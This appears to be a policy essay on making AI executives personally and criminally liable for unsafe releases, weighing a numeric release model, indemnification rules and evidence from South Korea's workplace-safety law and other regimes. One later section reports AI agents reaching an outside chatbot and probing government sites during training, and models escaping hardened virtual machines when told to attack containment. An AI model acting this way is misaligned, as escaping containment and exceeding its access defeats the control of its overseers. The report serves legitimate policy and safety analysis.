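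### Baker's drunk drivers

The economist Dean Baker (2026) argues in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* that AI executives will be more careful if they risk losing their money and spending much of the rest of their lives in prison. He is less worried about human extinction than about smaller disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. He expects nothing useful from President Trump's Justice Department and looks to state prosecutors instead.

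Baker wants to punish executives who push ahead without appropriate safeguards. His subtitle refers to "criminal negligence", and he is not asking for strict liability. His comparison with drunk driving is more useful than his threat of prison, because the police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. An AI law could similarly punish executives for missing safeguards before a disaster happens. Most of Baker's argument, however, is about what should happen to executives after a disaster.

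### A release decision in numbers

An example with hypothetical figures shows how much that choice can matter. An officer can release a model now, without a legally required safety test, or wait for the test, which would remove the extra danger.

- The officer owns s = 1% of the company.
- The company is worth A = $300 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe it out.
- Releasing now gains the company G = $2 billion.
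- It also adds p = 0.5% to the chance of a catastrophe.
- The catastrophe would do H = $1 trillion of harm.

Releasing now would cause society pH = $5 billion in expected harm for a gain of $2 billion, so the officer should wait. But the officer's share of the gain is sG = $20 million and their expected loss is only spA = $15 million, so they come out $5 million ahead by releasing.

The other shareholders also gain, by almost $500 million in total. Anyone who owns part of the company gains from an early release as long as p is below G/A, about 0.67%, but society loses once p is above G/H, or 0.2%. These thresholds differ because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. The officer's share cancels out of the comparison, so giving the officer more shares would not change the decision.

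Suppose the law punishes the officer if a catastrophe happens, with a penalty that feels as bad as losing F = $20 million, and prosecutors impose it after 20% of catastrophes. This adds 0.5% × 20% × $20 million, or $20,000, to the officer's expected loss. To reverse the decision, the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing $5 billion. Life in prison might feel that bad to someone very rich, but the DeCosters' three-month sentence probably would not.

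Now suppose the same penalty applies to skipping the test, and the regulator detects half of all skipped tests. The officer is now 500 times more likely to suffer the penalty than before, which adds 50% × $20 million, or $10 million, to the officer's expected loss. That loss is now $25 million, more than the $20 million gain, so the officer waits.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the table after the first three changes one figure and keeps the penalty for skipping the test.

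| Case | Officer's gain from releasing | Officer's expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal penalty | $20 million | $15 million | Release |
| Penalty after a catastrophe | $20 million | $15.02 million | Release |
| Penalty for skipping the test | $20 million | $25 million | Wait |
| Officer owns 5% of the company | $100 million | $85 million | Release |
| Early release gains the company $4 billion | $40 million | $25 million | Release |
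| Company is worth $100 billion | $20 million | $15 million | Release |
| Officer believes the added risk is 0.1% | $20 million | $13 million | Release |
| Regulator detects 20% of skipped tests | $20 million | $19 million | Release |

If the penalty for skipping the test felt as bad to the officer as losing $60 million, the officer would wait in all of those last five cases. A rich executive might well pay that much to avoid a few months in jail. But strict liability is easiest to defend when the penalty is light and carries little stigma. An officer who expects a $250 fine and no embarrassment has no reason to wait, and a penalty big enough to change a decision worth billions will be hard to describe as light.

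Much of the benefit in this example comes from punishing the skipped test, and a legislature could do that by fining the company. With the same 50% chance of detection, a company fine of just over $1 billion would remove the whole gain from releasing early for both the officer and the other shareholders. A company worth $300 billion can pay that, so the limit Shavell identified does not apply. But actual fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and an officer with a 1% stake would bear $10,000 of it. For that officer, a $20 million personal penalty is equivalent to a $2 billion company fine.

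The example leaves out a great deal. Most executives would hate to cause a catastrophe even if they lost nothing themselves, and they or their families might be among the victims. They might also fear a conviction far more than its expected cost would justify. But an officer may believe that a rival will release a similar model anyway, so waiting seems to achieve little. Real tests miss dangers, and nobody can estimate p with much confidence. The example also assumes that a catastrophe destroys the company. Under current law, a company that had not been negligent might survive and keep much of its value, which would leave its executives with even less to lose.

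### Deterring useful releases

The figure for G counts only what the company gains. If a model helps researchers find a new antibiotic, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit may hold back models that would do more good than harm. This is one reason Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability as the main rule. Weil replies that the government should pay for such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people.

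Personal liability makes the imbalance worse, because the officer bears the whole penalty but receives only a small share of the gain. Suppose a company has adapted a model to help hospitals read scans, and releasing it would earn the company $50 million. The staff have been careful, but the rules are complicated, and there is a 3% chance that they have overlooked a required step and that the officer will be convicted for it. If the officer considers the penalty as bad as losing $20 million, the expected loss is $600,000. The officer's 1% share of the gain is worth only $500,000, so the officer refuses to authorize the release and the hospitals don't get the model.

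An officer on a fixed salary with no shares would have even less reason to approve any release. The penalty therefore deters modest, useful releases most, while a founder with a 5% stake may still rush out a dangerous model.

Polinsky and Shavell similarly expected that when courts make mistakes, employees who might be punished despite meeting the standard will take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities, especially if they dislike risk. Under a strict rule, a careful officer can be convicted even when the court makes no mistake. A short, clear list of required tests would reduce the problem by leaving fewer steps to overlook.

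### Who pays the officer's fine

A company may end up paying a fine imposed on its executive. Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's fines and legal costs in a criminal case. Section 145 of the Delaware Code, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), requires that the officer acted in good faith, reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests or at least not opposed to them, and had "no reasonable cause to believe" it was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself create a presumption that the officer failed these tests.

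An officer convicted under a strict rule because a subordinate had hidden a missing test would probably qualify for reimbursement from the company, but an officer who knowingly skipped the test probably would not. Directors who are not parties to the case can approve the payment, and the company can advance defence costs if the officer promises to repay them should the claim for reimbursement fail.

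The company may also buy insurance for its officers, even against liabilities that it could not lawfully reimburse. Cooley's *Delaware Expands Use of Directors and Officers Captive Insurance* (2022) explains that insurers call this "Side A" cover. Delaware allows a company to provide it through a captive, which is an insurer the company owns. A captive must exclude deliberate crimes and knowing violations once a final judgment has established them, but a strict-liability conviction does not establish either. Many policies exclude criminal fines, however, so insurance may be more useful for legal costs.

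In the example, suppose that $15 million of the officer's $20 million penalty is a fine and the rest is embarrassment. If the company repays the fine, the penalty adds only $2.5 million to the officer's expected loss, and the officer again expects to gain from releasing early. Nobody can serve a jail sentence for the officer, but the company can pay the officer in advance for taking the risk. A $6 million bonus for meeting the launch date would make early release worthwhile for the officer even under the original penalty, and it would cost the company just over 1% of its $500 million expected gain.

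In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the company would not want to reimburse the employee, because the employee's carelessness costs it money. The release example is closer to the case Mullin and Snyder (2005) studied in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, where the company profits from the crime and pays an employee to commit it. They found that punishing employees can still help, particularly when the company could not pay a large enough fine itself. A company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not reimburse anyone, but one that has merely skipped a test is still solvent and can easily afford to.

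Mullin and Snyder found that banning companies from reimbursing their officers' fines is usually inefficient. Courts sometimes convict people at honest companies, and a ban burdens those companies relatively more than criminal ones. This objection is stronger under strict liability, which convicts some honest people by design. They found an exception where a ban helps prosecutors get evidence against the company, because an officer who has to pay the fine personally has a reason to cooperate in return for a lower one.

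A legislature could allow a company to pay for an officer's defence but not the fine. Congress has banned companies from paying their officers' fines under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. Such a ban would not stop a company from paying an officer a bonus for launching a model. To remove the company's reason to offer that bonus, the law would also have to fine the company more than the company expected to gain from skipping a pre-release test.

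Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies are already struggling to buy as much insurance as they want, and that some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer or its own investors agreed to cover the risk. The Future of Life Institute's bill might accidentally prevent such insurance because, read literally, it would void policies that cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The provision is meant to protect customers and smaller firms, and would void any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover that liability.

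## What studies show about personal liability and safety

Economic models can show why personal liability might make executives more careful, but testing whether it does takes data. Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect of an officer's conviction by comparing the compliance records of food, drug and chemical companies before and after a conviction in their industry. The best substitute evidence comes from South Korea, which since 2022 has threatened chief executives with prison if they neglect safety and a worker dies. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that the Korean law saves lives.

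### The missing study of Park cases

*Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2022) reviewed prosecutions of drug and device executives under the Park doctrine. In all but three cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved in the misconduct, though the doctrine requires neither. This supports the former prosecutors who say that "pure" strict liability cases are rare, and does so without relying on defence lawyers' memories. The review also found that most large settlements with the Justice Department over the previous two decades led to no individual liability for executives. It argues that reviving the doctrine could protect patients better, but a count of prosecutions cannot show whether companies behaved better afterwards.

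Officials have long believed that prosecutions influence other firms. Sam Fine, the FDA's associate commissioner for compliance, wrote in 1976 that prosecuting firms can have "an important and dramatic impact on their peers," according to the Food and Drug Law Institute. Fine knew the industry well, but this was his impression, and it concerned firms rather than their officers.

A proper study would be difficult because there are few cases, prosecutors pick the worst ones, and they often charge the company at the same time. For example, if egg farms tested more carefully after 2010, the cause might have been the salmonella outbreak, the federal testing rule that took effect that summer, or the DeCosters' later prison sentences, and we can't tell which from one prosecution.

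### A law aimed at chief executives

South Korea used to punish plant managers for fatal accidents while chief executives at headquarters neglected safety spending, according to a lawyer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*. The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) was the legislature's response. It places duties on the person who represents a business and has general supervision of it, or who has comparable charge of its safety. That executive must:

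- set up and run a safety management system, with enough staff and money
- make and carry out a plan to stop an accident from happening again
- comply with government orders to correct hazards
- take the managerial steps needed to meet other safety laws

The duties extend to contractors' workers if the company actually controls the place or equipment.

If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. The Act itself sets no maximum prison term for deaths, but the maximum is seven years for accidents that cause only serious injuries or illness. A court can also fine the company up to 5 billion won over a death, unless the company took proper care to prevent the executive's violation.

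The Act is not a strict liability law, because a death is not enough to convict anyone. Suppose a crane cable snaps and kills a worker. A chief executive who had paid for inspections and made sure they happened should be innocent, while one who had cut the inspection budget might be guilty even without knowing about the cable. Prosecutors must show that the executive breached a duty and that the breach led to the death. An American court applying *Park* would not require proof of either, but the penalty would usually be much lighter.

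The duties leave executives a good deal of freedom so that managers can build a system suited to their own workplace. The research arm of a South Korean union federation, 민주노동연구원 (2025), traces this freedom to Britain's corporate manslaughter law, which influenced the drafting. California similarly lets each AI developer write its own safety framework.

A separate chapter of the Act applies the same penalties when defective products kill members of the public. Such cases resemble an AI release more than factory accidents do, but the Act defines a product as movable property, which probably excludes a model offered online.

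The workplace rules took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and in January 2024 for those with 5 to 49. Smaller businesses are exempt, and construction had its own threshold based on project cost. Because the rules took effect in stages, researchers can compare businesses that the law covered with others that it did not yet cover.

### Many convictions and little prison

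Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* reports that trial courts convicted in all of the first 22 cases, up to August 2024, but sent only three chief executives to prison. Most of the others received suspended sentences, which normally keep a person out of prison unless they offend again within a set period.

A year later the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's legislature, surveyed all 1,252 cases under the Act, with results reported in Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Of these, 917, or 73%, were still under investigation. In the completed prosecutions, courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in ordinary criminal cases. They suspended 85.7% of sentences, compared with 36.5% in ordinary cases. The average fine was 72.8 million won, about $55,000.

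Sentences have not become noticeably harsher since. Convictions of 39 executives and managers became final in the first half of 2026, over accidents that killed 38 workers. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. In November a court gave a former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a suspended two-year sentence. 김's *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 '집유'…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (2026) reports that five workers had died at the company's Gunsan plant since the Act took effect.

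The heaviest sentence followed a fire at the battery maker Aricell in June 2024, which killed 23 workers. A district court gave the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, 15 years. An appeals court cut this to four, which the Supreme Court upheld on October 20, 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). Park's son, the chief operating officer, got seven years. *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026) reports that the courts found Aricell had failed to deal with the explosion risks of making lithium batteries.

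Much of the reduction resulted from the wording of a safety rule. The rule required emergency exits in buildings with work areas for hazardous materials, but did not explicitly require them on floors without such areas. The appeals court held that it could not punish Park for breaching an unwritten duty. Judges are likely to read AI laws just as narrowly. An executive facing years in prison could argue, for example, that a rule requiring tests for each "new model" does not cover a retrained one.

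Courts have also been reluctant to convict people at the top of companies. A quarry run by Sampyo Industries collapsed two days after the Act took effect. Prosecutors charged the group's chairman, Jeong Do-won, alleging that he had approved a dangerous digging method. In February 2026 a judge found too little evidence of this and acquitted him. Sampyo had a separate chief executive with a safety staff and budget, and there was no evidence that Jeong had kept that executive from doing the job. Prosecutors appealed.

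Unlike a court applying *Park*, the Sampyo judge required proof that the chairman had used his power in a way that contributed to the accident. A founder who controls an AI company but leaves safety to a hired chief executive would therefore be much less likely to be convicted under the Korean approach.

The Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission has begun to prepare guidelines for the offence, according to the lawyer Jeong (2026), so sentences may become more consistent. The Act's results so far mostly show the effect of a criminal record and a long investigation, with a small chance of prison. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if chief executives regularly went to jail.

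### Deaths since 2022

South Korea's labour ministry publishes a count of deaths that lead to an official accident investigation. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the figures for the first nine months of each year:

| January to September | Deaths | Businesses covered by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | 50 or more employees |
| 2023 | 459 | 50 or more employees |
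| 2024 | 443 | 5 or more employees (from late January) |
| 2025 | 457 | 5 or more employees |
| 2026 | 366 | 5 or more employees |

The ministry began this series only in 2022, the year the Act took effect, so it has no figure from before the Act to confirm the apparent success. An older series, based on workers' compensation, counted 828 deaths in 2021, but it includes deaths that the newer one leaves out, so the newer series' lower count does not show that deaths fell.

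Workplaces were also getting safer long before the Act. The rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, according to Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*. That is an average fall of about 6% a year, so deaths would probably have kept falling after 2022 without any new law. The earlier decline was uneven, though. The annual toll stayed at about 970 from 2016 to 2018, according to Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Accident Deaths 1000→500"… Government Fails to Reduce Even by 200*, and then dropped to 855 in 2019. Because the toll could drop this sharply before the Act, a single good year afterward is weak evidence that the Act reduced deaths.

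The timing of the declines also does not fit especially well with the Act having caused them. Deaths fell by a tenth between 2022 and 2023 and then hardly changed for two years, even though the Act started to cover far more businesses in 2024. The large fall came in 2026, when coverage did not change. Officials credited stricter inspections and better workplace safety measures. Fear of punishment may also have contributed, since the district court had imposed the 15-year Aricell sentence in September 2025, but the totals are not enough to separate its effect from that of inspections.

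Construction accounts for about two thirds of the 2026 decline. Building sites may have become safer, but a fall in building work may also have contributed. Bizhankook reports that construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024. Employment in the industry fell much less, by 0.4% and 2.3%, so the slump probably explains only part of the drop in deaths in those years. Kim (2024) reports that in 2024 the government declined to credit the Act for the previous year's 7.1% fall in deaths.

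Even the basic totals are slightly uncertain. Kim's percentage implies about 644 deaths in 2022, but Jeong gives 623 for that year and 589 for 2024. Deaths fell by either 9% or 5% over the Act's first two years, depending on which 2022 figure is right.

### Comparing covered and uncovered businesses

The law's staged start allows a better test than the national totals. Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, applied difference-in-differences to national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023. This method compares changes at businesses the law covered with changes at the others. If the death rate fell by 10% at covered businesses and by 6% at the others, the estimated effect of the law would be a fall of four percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A construction slump that hit both groups equally would not affect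 the estimate.

The study found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. Occupational disease rates did fall significantly in construction, relative to businesses the law did not cover. I would not put much weight on that result. The study tested several outcomes in several industries, so one could easily look significant by chance, and many occupational diseases take years to develop.

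A null result from this design is also weak evidence that the law does nothing. One reason is that the number of deaths varies by chance. About 180 people died at workplaces with 50 or more employees in the first nine months of 2025, and chance alone would typically move a number of that size by about 7% in either direction, so a real improvement of 5% could easily go undetected. Accidents that kill many people at once, like the Aricell fire, increase this variation.

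The other reason is that the law probably affected the comparison group. Businesses with 5 to 49 employees knew they would be covered from 2024 and could start preparing. Large companies had to protect their contractors' workers, many of whom work for small firms. Some small workplaces were covered all along. In January 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court rejected an argument that the Act did not apply to an accident because the plant had fewer than 50 workers (대법원, 2026). Any study that sorts accidents by workplace size may therefore have put some covered plants in the wrong group. If the Act made both groups safer, the difference between them would understate its effect.

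The National Assembly Research Service reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. The 2024 extension might explain that fall, but those workplaces had been outside the law for two of its first three years, and the bigger companies, which had been covered the longest, showed no such improvement. The 2026 figures do not help much, because deaths fell by about as much at large workplaces (21%) as at smaller ones (19%).

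Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, give a theoretical reason why personal liability might have only a small effect on safety. They modelled managers and workers as players in a game and found that making managers more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents. The result depends on how much control managers have over what workers do. A chief executive can buy safety harnesses but can't make every roofer wear one. This objection probably applies less to AI releases, which a chief executive can control directly, than to research.

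Another possible explanation is that most executives will never face prosecution under the Act, however careless they are. At the 2021 death rate, a business with 100 workers would expect a fatal accident about once in 230 years. Even if neglect tripled the risk, its chief executive would probably retire before anyone died. The heads of very large manufacturers and builders can expect deaths much more often, so they have more reason to worry. An AI law that punished executives only after a catastrophe would leave nearly all of them in the same position as the small firm's chief executive.

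Some research examines what companies do, which cannot settle whether fewer workers die. The union institute surveyed safety staff on both the labour and management sides about whether companies had set up safety systems and were running them. This is useful to know, but a company can have a complete system on paper and still have a dangerous factory. *The impact of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act on corporate ESG*, a paper by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo, found that stricter safety rules may discourage long-term investment in environmental, social and governance projects because they raise short-term costs and uncertainty, according to Asia Business Daily.

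I think the Act may have prevented some deaths, but a large immediate effect is unlikely. If it had cut deaths at big companies by a third in its first two years, somebody would probably have noticed.

### Liability for pollution and for false accounts

The clearest evidence that liability affects safety comes from a study of companies. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines the effects of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Before the decision, some federal courts had made parent companies pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution because they controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court required more, such as proof that the parent itself had helped to run the polluting plant. This gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little where courts had already required more than control.

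Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups and found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The plants seem to have spent less on equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and their production did not increase. This is roughly what Shavell's model of the judgment-proof company predicts.

The legal change resembles the choice between *Park* and an ordinary criminal law, because it replaced a rule based on control with one based on participation. Pollution rose after the change. But the liability was civil, so no executive risked prison. The companies also reported their own emissions, although a company that wanted to hide pollution would presumably have done so both before and after the decision. The study supports making AI companies pay for harm more than it supports convicting their officers.

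Evidence about executives themselves comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the U.S. Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Among other things, the law requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts and makes it a crime to knowingly certify false ones. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared public companies in the United States with those in Britain and Canada before and after the law. Several measures of risk-taking, including spending on research and new equipment, fell in the United States relative to the other two countries.

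It is hard to say how much of this came from personal liability. The law also gave independent directors a bigger role and imposed new rules on internal controls, and American companies may have had other reasons to be cautious after the technology crash. The certification crime requires knowledge, so it doesn't test strict liability. Bargeron and colleagues also did not measure whether companies gave up foolish risks or good ones. An AI company that cuts its research budget would count as more cautious by their measure, but its models could become more dangerous if it cuts safety research.

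### Being caught and being punished severely

Criminologists have found that the chance of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence does, although supporters of personal liability usually emphasise prison. Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the evidence of a deterrent effect is much stronger for the certainty of apprehension than for the severity of punishment. Adding years to an already long sentence seems to deter very little, but visible policing can prevent crime by convincing people that they would be caught.

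Nearly all of this research is about street crime. A chief executive has lawyers to explain the penalties and far more to lose than a typical burglar, so severe penalties might deter executives more. There is little direct evidence either way. But even a 20-year sentence may not deter a chief executive if the violation is unlikely to come to light.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the best summary of research on companies, combined the results of several dozen studies of corporate crime and its deterrence. Using several measures together, such as inspections, advice and penalties, had the most consistent effects. The evidence for punishment alone was weak, but this does not prove that punishment fails, because courts punish companies too rarely to provide much evidence and the studies covered very different crimes. Hardly any of this research bears on strict liability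 for individual officers.

South Korea's experience in 2026 fits this pattern, if officials are right that inspections drove the fall in deaths. An inspector who finds a missing guardrail can order the company to fix it before anyone falls. A company is also more likely to be inspected than to have a fatal accident.

### How closely the evidence fits an AI release

In a frontier AI release, a senior executive usually makes the decision, the harm people fear most is rare but enormous, and a skipped test can stay hidden. None of the available studies matches all three of these features. The table lists the closest matches first.

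| Evidence | Who faced liability | Harm | Violation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean workplace law | Chief executives | Hundreds of deaths a year | Often hidden until a worker dies | No clear reduction in deaths |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Executives, directors and companies | Occasional large frauds | Usually hidden | Less risk-taking; no measure of safety |
| *Bestfoods* decision | Parent companies | Continual pollution | Partly visible through companies' own reports | Emissions rose 5% to 9% when liability narrowed |
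| Review of corporate crime | Companies and managers | Varied | Varied | Combined measures worked best; weak evidence for punishment alone |
| Nagin's reviews | Mostly street offenders | Frequent | Often visible | Certainty deters more than severity |

The Korean law comes first because it threatens executives with prison for failing to prevent harm. If its effects are small, that should lower expectations for a similar AI law, though how much depends on the AI law's design. The Korean Act applies only after an accident, whereas a law against skipping a required test could apply before one happens.

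The pollution study ranks lower because no officer was at risk of personal liability, but it has the most convincing design. It therefore deserves more weight than the others on the broader question of whether legal liability changes how much companies spend on prevention. The Sarbanes-Oxley study is closer to AI in one respect, because false accounts are as easy to hide as false test reports. Its main lesson is that executives may respond to liability by taking fewer risks of every kind, including worthwhile ones.

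Strict liability itself is almost untested. The Korean Act requires a breach of duty, the Sarbanes-Oxley crime requires knowledge, and the American prosecutions closest to strict liability are too few and too selectively brought to study. A legislature that dropped the fault requirement for AI executives would be relying on theory to predict any extra deterrence.

An AI law would also be harder to evaluate than the Korean one. South Korea has hundreds of workplace deaths a year across many workplaces, and researchers still can't tell whether the Act works. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they may cause no catastrophes with or without the law. A regulator could instead count how often audits find a missing or falsified test. If it started auditing a year or two before the criminal penalties took effect, it would have earlier figures for comparison, which the Korean labour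 ministry's series lacks.

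## How AI companies might change their releases, spending and records

Studies of past laws do not settle whether threatening executives with punishment makes the public safer. How executives at AI companies would respond is somewhat easier to predict. Some responses, such as testing more before a release, would help the public, but others, such as telling staff to stop putting their worries in writing, could leave it worse off.

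### Testing more and releasing later

In October 2026 Giorgos Tsetis, the entrepreneur who wants AI leaders to be personally accountable, described how that kind of exposure affected him at Nutrafol, the hair-growth supplement company he led for almost a decade. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers supplements, so he faced the same doctrine as John Park. He recalls pushing his teams to find risks and add safeguards before anything went wrong. He also says he made sure problems reached him before anyone could downplay them, and was willing to slow down or say no even when money was at stake.

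Tsetis is recalling his own good management, and nobody can know how he would have run Nutrafol without the threat. He also invests in Anthropic and xAI, and he thinks accountability could win AI companies the consumer trust it won Nutrafol. He may therefore expect to profit from the rule he recommends, although investors seldom ask for more legal risk for the people who run their companies. Truth in Advertising's *Nutrafol's Widespread Deceptive Marketing Campaign* (2023), a consumer group's complaint to federal regulators, accused the company of breaking the law in its marketing. The complaint proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason not to treat Nutrafol as a good example of what personal liability achieves.

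An AI executive who faced a penalty for skipping a required test would probably wait for the results before releasing the model. The delay benefits the public only if the company learns something in the meantime, and it would learn little from rerunning tests the model has already passed.

A company can learn more from a staged release than from testing alone. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. If the company first gives the model to 500 customers who each have 20 conversations a day, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will encounter the behaviour within three days. Somebody still has to notice it, and the company must be able to withdraw the model, which it cannot do if it has published the weights.

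### Slowing down without the threat

AI companies have recently slowed down even though no executive risked a conviction. After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20, 2026, OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed this work on October 1. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

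Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

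If companies slowed down after a strict liability law passed, the law would therefore deserve less credit than it might seem. But these pauses are a poor guide to what companies would do if left alone, because lawmakers were already pressing them to slow down and executives may have acted partly to head off stricter laws. OpenAI's pause also followed an incident, and either company could reverse its decision. After an earlier round of slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

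Personal liability would probably have the most effect on developers that have not slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least shown that they will sometimes stop.

### A safety team that can stop the work

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring its safety teams to pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of an alert that the alarm is false. Its monitoring tools are meant to send that alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing the monitoring uses.

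OpenAI adopted this rule without any threat to its officers, so liability is not necessary to create such a team, but it might help to keep one. A company can quietly weaken a safety team's powers when a launch is late, but an officer who would be personally liable for a missed check has a reason to object. The officer would also tolerate more false alarms than shareholders would, because stopping a run costs the company money, while missing a real danger could get the officer convicted. That extra caution seems desirable for a model that might help with biological weapons, but for a minor update it would mostly waste money.

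Strict liability should also make executives want to hear about problems early. Under a law that punishes only people who knew, a chief executive is safer not hearing about a skipped test. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that it was deliberate. Under strict liability, ignorance gives no protection, and an early warning leaves time to run the test. This may be the best practical argument for dropping the knowledge requirement.

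Staff still have to be willing to speak up. An engineer who forgot to run a test may be more afraid to admit it if the mistake could make the chief executive criminally liable.

### Fewer written warnings

An officer may want to hear about a problem but not want it in writing. Even under the Park doctrine, which allows conviction without proof of knowledge, evidence of what the officer knew can lead to a heavier sentence or a felony charge. The officer is therefore safest discussing the problem frankly without recording it, but the company then loses a record that its engineers might need later.

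Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good records reduce a developer's legal risk. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that a company can reduce its liability by thoroughly documenting how it manages risk. This makes sense where liability depends on negligence, because the records help prove that the company was careful. The argument is weaker under strict liability, where proof of care does not prevent a conviction, though it may help at sentencing or support a claim that the executive was powerless to prevent the offense.

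AI companies currently publish a good deal that prosecutors could use as evidence. After the September incident, OpenAI wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that the incident exposed a gap in its controls. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes how the company's models, when told to attack its containment, escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. Other developers can check their systems for the same weaknesses. If executives were criminally liable for every containment failure, OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against publishing these details.

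### What happened to two security chiefs

Prosecutors and regulators have already pursued corporate security chiefs personally. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company's security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting software flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025.

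Timothy Brown held a similar job at SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers used to get into American government agencies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a civil suit against him and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Its complaint relied heavily on internal messages and presentations, including an engineer's warning that the company's remote-access setup was "not very secure." A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

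Sullivan was convicted for hiding a breach, which gives security chiefs a reason to disclose one, but Brown's case suggests that a candid internal warning can end up in a complaint. Security chiefs who supported Brown warned the court that the case would discourage frank discussion of weaknesses. Brown ultimately won, but only after two years in which others in the industry could see regulators quoting his company's internal documents.

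Neither case involved strict liability, and there is little direct evidence of how security staff changed what they wrote afterwards. The evidence about lawyers is better. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed dozens of people who deal with data breaches. Companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators so that attorney-client privilege or a related protection will keep the findings out of court. The study found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, which makes it harder for companies to learn from the breach.

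An AI company could put its safety tests under a lawyer's direction for the same reason, but the protection has limits. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over an outside report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Privilege also covers only communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a prosecutor could still find out that a model had failed a test. The engineers, however, might never get a clear explanation of why it failed.

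### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation offers better evidence on whether people report mistakes when they do not fear punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

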